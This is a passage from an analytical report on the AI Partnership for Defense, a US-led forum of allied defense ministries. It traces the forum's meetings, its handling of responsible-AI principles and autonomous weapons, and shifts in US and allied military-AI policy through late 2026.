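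The members had not set ethics aside entirely. In *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021), Stanley-Lockman counted responsible AI as the focus of the first two meetings and found that the talks had dealt more with policies and processes than with the technical means of exchanging data. Discussing data and staff next also made sense, because a ministry that has lost track of where its data came from cannot make an AI system traceable, and staff who do not understand a model cannot exercise appropriate care in using it. Most likely, the members left their differences over principles unsettled and moved on to practical problems they shared. That would have kept a voluntary forum going but postponed questions like the one France had raised about control.

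Some of the smaller allies may also have been waiting for NATO, which was preparing the principles it adopted in October 2021. Stanley-Lockman thought such countries might prefer following a joint position to writing a national one and revising it later. Their silence that year did not necessarily mean that they agreed or had doubts.

### Rivalry with China and Russia

In *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Trabucco wrote that the United States had created the forum to keep its lead over China and Russia in military AI. She welcomed the partnership but thought it lacked a strategy beyond shared values. She also expected trouble from the members' differing legal obligations, especially European limits on the use of data. Stanley-Lockman found that the main European data law has exceptions for defense, which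 narrows the concern about data, but it remains for the countries that apply the law to their forces anyway.

Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, denied that the forum was a bloc. "It's not about countering anybody," he said in Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020). He added that he would welcome America's competitors adopting responsible AI, and that the members were rallying around human rights, digital liberty and the law of war.

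Beall's answer plausibly describes what delegates discussed, and countries can share values whether or not they have a common rival. But it is harder to accept as an explanation of why the Pentagon wanted the forum. Esper had repeatedly denounced Chinese and Russian uses of AI. In its release on the May meeting, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center itself referred to making the most of alliances in "an era of great power competition".

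Rivalry with China gives governments a reason to announce agreement before they have worked out the details, though it does not make their shared values insincere. It also applies to some members more than others. France also objected to American dominance in AI, and uniting against China would not resolve that dispute.

### The missing subject of autonomous weapons

None of the JAIC's published summaries of the three meetings lists lethal autonomous weapons as a topic. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. A week after the first meeting, The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, questioned how countries could have specific discussions about military AI without discussing the weapons that might use it. It also noted that governments had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

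One reply is that the allies already had another place to discuss autonomous weapons. As Stanley-Lockman noted, diplomats had been debating the subject since 2013 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Intelligence software, logistics and other military AI had received much less attention. The Pentagon had also had a separate policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Keeping the subjects apart meant defense officials could make progress on testing or training without waiting for a treaty. Stanley-Lockman left autonomous weapons out of her own study partly for these reasons.

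That division was easier for Washington than for some of its partners. The German governing parties had written a ban on lethal autonomous weapons into their coalition agreement, and analysts described how hard it was to discuss military AI in Germany without the conversation turning to these weapons. The omission also limits the study's finding of broad agreement, which does not cover the subject on which the allies were perhaps most likely to disagree.

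Decisions made in a separate forum could still affect how the allies worked together. In a May 2021 interview that Stanley-Lockman quotes, Yll Bajraktari, executive director of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, warned that if America's allies joined a ban and the United States did not, the split "would likely hinder allied military interoperability". He was arguing against a ban, but a supporter of one could accept his prediction and conclude that the allies needed to talk about these weapons sooner.

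## The partnership after Patel, October 2021 to December 2026

Patel left the JAIC on 1 October 2021. She had concentrated on guidance for applying the five principles, which was still a draft when she left, according to FedScoop's *DOD’s AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs*. MeriTalk reported that her farewell note said there was "still much more to do". The partnership's members met again less than three weeks later to discuss a subject close to the question she had raised about shared tools and processes.

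### The 2022 pathway

Hicks had asked for a strategy on responsible AI by late October 2021, but she didn't sign it until June 2022. The strategy, the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), divided her six tenets into 64 lines of effort, or tasks for particular offices. These tasks were meant to produce, among other things, the tools and processes for applying the principles throughout a system's life, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

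The goal of the tenet covering allies was to promote a shared understanding of responsible AI through work at home and abroad. The drafters also argued that building ethics in from the start would help the Department keep its allies' trust as it worked with them to promote "democratic norms and international standards". Patel had made a similar argument about suppliers. But almost any meeting promotes shared understanding to some degree, so the Department could meet the tenet's goal without agreeing on a common test or document with any ally.

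In 2022 the Department merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over responsible AI work and the partnership.

### The later meetings

The forum's subjects after Patel left were mostly practical:

| Meeting | Date | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 20–21 October 2021 | Britain | Governance |
| Fifth | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada | Partnerships with industry and universities |
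| Seventh | 7–8 June 2023 | United States and Norway | High-quality data |
| Ninth | 10–11 April 2024 | United States | Acquisition and partnerships |
| Tenth | 28 October 2024 | United States | Responsible AI |
| Eleventh | 25 June 2025 | United States | AI use cases |

The CDAO added command and control to its list of the forum's topics between the seventh and ninth meetings, so the eighth meeting probably dealt with that subject.

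Britain was the first country other than the United States to host the forum. Delegates discussed policies, standards, regulation and ways of managing risk, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). British and American officials described its purpose a little differently. Steve Meers, who headed the AI center at Britain's defense laboratory, wanted members to be clear and to "agree on the responsible application of AI". In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*, Groen said governance was "not one size fits all" and each country could apply what it heard to its own solution. The two views are compatible if members were meant to agree on aims and choose their own methods, as Patel seems to have wanted.

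American officials continued to describe the forum as a place for learning. At Canada's meeting, delegates compared their approaches to working with companies and used invented scenarios to find common problems, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022). After the seventh meeting, John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, said that partners could learn from others and "adopt solutions unique to their individual circumstances", the CDAO reported. The ninth meeting was about sharing experience of buying AI and attracting talent, according to the CDAO (2024).

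In October 2024, four years after their first meeting, the members met in person for the first time, in Reston, Virginia. They returned to responsible AI, with panels and tabletop exercises on how to put it into practice. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) credits the confidential setting with encouraging candor. It reports no agreed text or standard. Officials are more likely to admit that a safeguard failed if nobody will quote them, but confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the delegates resolved any of the differences over control and civilian rules that were visible in 2021.

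At the eleventh meeting, speakers presented uses of AI and described how they had put prototypes into practice. They also covered "AI and mission autonomy" (CDAO, 2025). This topic may have brought the forum closer to the subject of autonomous weapons, which the summaries of its early meetings don't mention.

By then the forum had slowed. Its members held five meetings in the first 18 months and six in the next 39, well short of the three a year Beall had hoped for. It still had 16 members, and the CDAO had run the last three listed meetings without an allied co-host. It is unclear whether the members have met since June 2025.

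### Common tools

None of these official accounts reports that the members adopted a common tool, standard or process. The nearest equivalent was the Pentagon's own guidelines and toolkits. In October 2024, Hicks said that their outside users included international allies and partners, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). She did not name the countries or explain how they used the material. Allied ministries may have adapted the toolkits heavily or only consulted them, and consultation alone would be a much weaker form of agreement.

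Patel's later views suggest why sharing a toolkit would not be enough. After leaving government, she told MIT Sloan Management Review that she strongly disagreed with the claim that organizations' responsible AI programs deal effectively with the risks of third-party tools. She explained that two organizations may have documents and processes for the same problem that work differently in practice, and that they need to reconcile the differences. She also thought a buyer should keep evaluating a tool after buying it.

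She was discussing organizations in general, but a ministry that receives an American model has the same difficulty. For example, the American developers and the ministry's testers might both use a risk assessment, but the developers might complete theirs once before release while the ministry repeats its own after every update. Both would have a responsible AI program, but the ministry would still lack what it needed to approve the model's next version.

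### NATO's and Britain's principles

Governments made more progress on written principles outside the partnership. NATO adopted six of its own in the same week as the fourth meeting, and Britain published five in June 2022 in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. An article in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from a center at the US Military Academy, credited these two documents and the American pathway with establishing "a global, trusted AI ecosystem". That is generous, but the three sets of principles do line up fairly well:

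| United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability | No separate principle; human control comes under responsibility |
| No separate principle; existing law applies | Lawfulness | No separate principle; existing law applies |
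| None | None | Human-centricity |

NATO's wording is often very close to the Pentagon's, especially on reliability and governability. NATO also kept the phrase about "appropriate" levels of judgment and care, which its members can likewise interpret differently.

Nine of the partnership's 16 members belonged to NATO at the time, and Finland and Sweden have joined since, so eleven now belong to an alliance with a common text. That text is much firmer evidence of agreement than anything the partnership has published. It is hard to say how much the partnership contributed to it. The partnership's members had been discussing ethics together for a year, but the American principles had been public for longer, and NATO had its own staff to draft a policy.

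The British policy differs from the Pentagon's in two ways that could matter in a joint operation. Its principle of human-centricity requires officials to consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. Its principle of responsibility covers accountability for outcomes, which the Pentagon had left out of its own.

Suppose British and American officers use the same software to plan supply routes, and it sends a convoy over a bridge that cannot carry the weight. An American review might find that the developers and operators had all exercised appropriate care, which would satisfy the American principle. The British would still have to establish who was accountable for the collapse. The principles may differ less in practice than in wording, because American commanders answer for results under other rules.

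The United States also sought support well beyond its allies. In February 2023, it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration is not legally binding. Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the declaration built on the Defense Department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomy in weapons, according to an article carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

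DefenseScoop reported that almost 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, including Israel, a partnership member outside NATO. Paul Robards, an Australian defense official, told DefenseScoop that signing was part of Australia's "commitment to building trust with our partners and allies". His comment gives some support from an ally to the idea that common principles help create trust, although he did not describe a system that Australia had accepted because of them.

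### American policy in 2026

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, by then called the Secretary of War, redefined responsible AI in a new AI strategy, in a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers. He also told the Department to use models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military applications, and to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

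He was blunter in a speech that month, saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the Department used securely and within the law.

One of the five principles is called "Equitable," but it concerns unintended bias, which is narrower than what Hegseth was attacking. If a model recognizes trucks well in desert footage but badly in snow because its developers had few winter images, correcting it has nothing to do with social ideology, and a truthful model would need the same correction. Hegseth therefore clearly rejected the word, but possibly not everything the Department had done under it.

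The five principles appear to remain formally in force. The strategy does not mention or repeal them, although Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with his memo, which could eventually change them. Nine months later, GAO still described responsible AI as the approach that puts the principles into effect, and it used the 2022 pathway to explain which offices were responsible for what.

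Some of their content has also survived in newer policy. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that calls for systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These requirements roughly match the reliable, governable and responsible principles. The fact sheet has no obvious counterpart to the traceable principle, and the only bias it mentions is ideological. Trump also ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapons.

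However, the principles probably have less influence than they did. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a board that could waive requirements not found in statute, and the principles came from a secretary's memo rather than from statute. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy was meant to remove. Hegseth's own list omits responsible AI but includes testing and certification, on which the principle of reliability depends.

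Staffing was another weakness. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The new strategy was only weeks old, so it cannot explain the whole shortage. The pathway left most of the work to the military services and agencies, but Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to officials, projects there did not always closely follow the guidelines. The projects that GAO surveyed included weapons with target recognition.

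Procurement changed direction too. Patel's team had put responsible AI into the JAIC's requests to companies. In October 2026, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief sent buyers guidance supporting Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

The strategy deals with allies in one sentence, about using their access, capabilities, investments and insights to support shared objectives. Several other provisions would also affect them. For example, Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. An ally that had spent six months testing one version might find that the American unit beside it had changed models several times in the meantime.

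"Any lawful use" also depends on whose law applies. Britain has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If a shared planning tool recommended these weapons for a target, an American officer might lawfully consider the advice, while a British officer could not act on it. A promise by each partner to obey the law would not settle such cases, so the partners would need to settle them before an operation.

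The American position on control has moved closer to the French one. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to ensure that nobody outside, "commercial or otherwise", can without prior approval disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. France wanted control over the technology it used for similar reasons. An ally that relies on an American model could now ask for the same protection.

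### The February 2026 summit

Less than a month after the strategy appeared, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the third in a series that began in The Hague. Governments could endorse a non-binding 20-point declaration covering human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* (2026) reported that 35 countries initially endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

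More governments endorsed it later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. They include 13 of the partnership's 16 members: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. Estonia, Israel and the United States are not listed.

Most of the allies agreed to this document, but the United States, which had brought them together, did not. The subjects listed by Capacity are hard to distinguish from commitments the Pentagon had already made, so they do not explain the American decision. A government can accept each point and still object to signing a joint text, perhaps because it expects later texts to be stricter.

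Other countries besides the United States also held back. More than 50 had endorsed the outcome of the first summit and more than 60 that of the second, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that some delegates in Spain said tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. If they were right, the declaration is an imperfect measure of what governments think about military AI, whether or not they signed.

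### Stanley's view of the allies

Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth had chosen to lead the CDAO, told a cybersecurity conference on 8 September 2026 that American allies and partners were "behind," according to MeriTalk. He said they lacked the resources, experience and scale of the United States, which was working with several of them to understand their needs and help them avoid its own expensive mistakes. He summarized the advice as "Go this way instead," and said it was showing results with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and with several NATO and Asian allies.

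The article does not mention the partnership, and Stanley was talking about getting AI into use, not ethics. He was also frank about American failures, and a smaller ministry would be glad not to pay for the same ones. But he described a relationship in which the United States gives directions, which Culberson had wanted the forum to avoid.

Allies with less computing power than the United States can still be ahead in deciding which uses of AI to permit. Australia had a practical method for assessing ethical risk in 2020, and Britain's policy on outcomes goes further than the Pentagon's. But countries that depend on the United States for models and data may find it hard to argue for their own approaches. They might adopt American tools and processes because they have no affordable alternative. That would make their equipment more compatible, but it would not show that they accepted the principles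 behind those tools and processes.

On 13 November 2026, the Department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The Department said that existing programs and "defense partnerships" would continue uninterrupted (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), but its announcement did not name the AI Partnership for Defense. The office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and his deputy (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), so it no longer shows the public who is in charge of responsible AI or work with allies.
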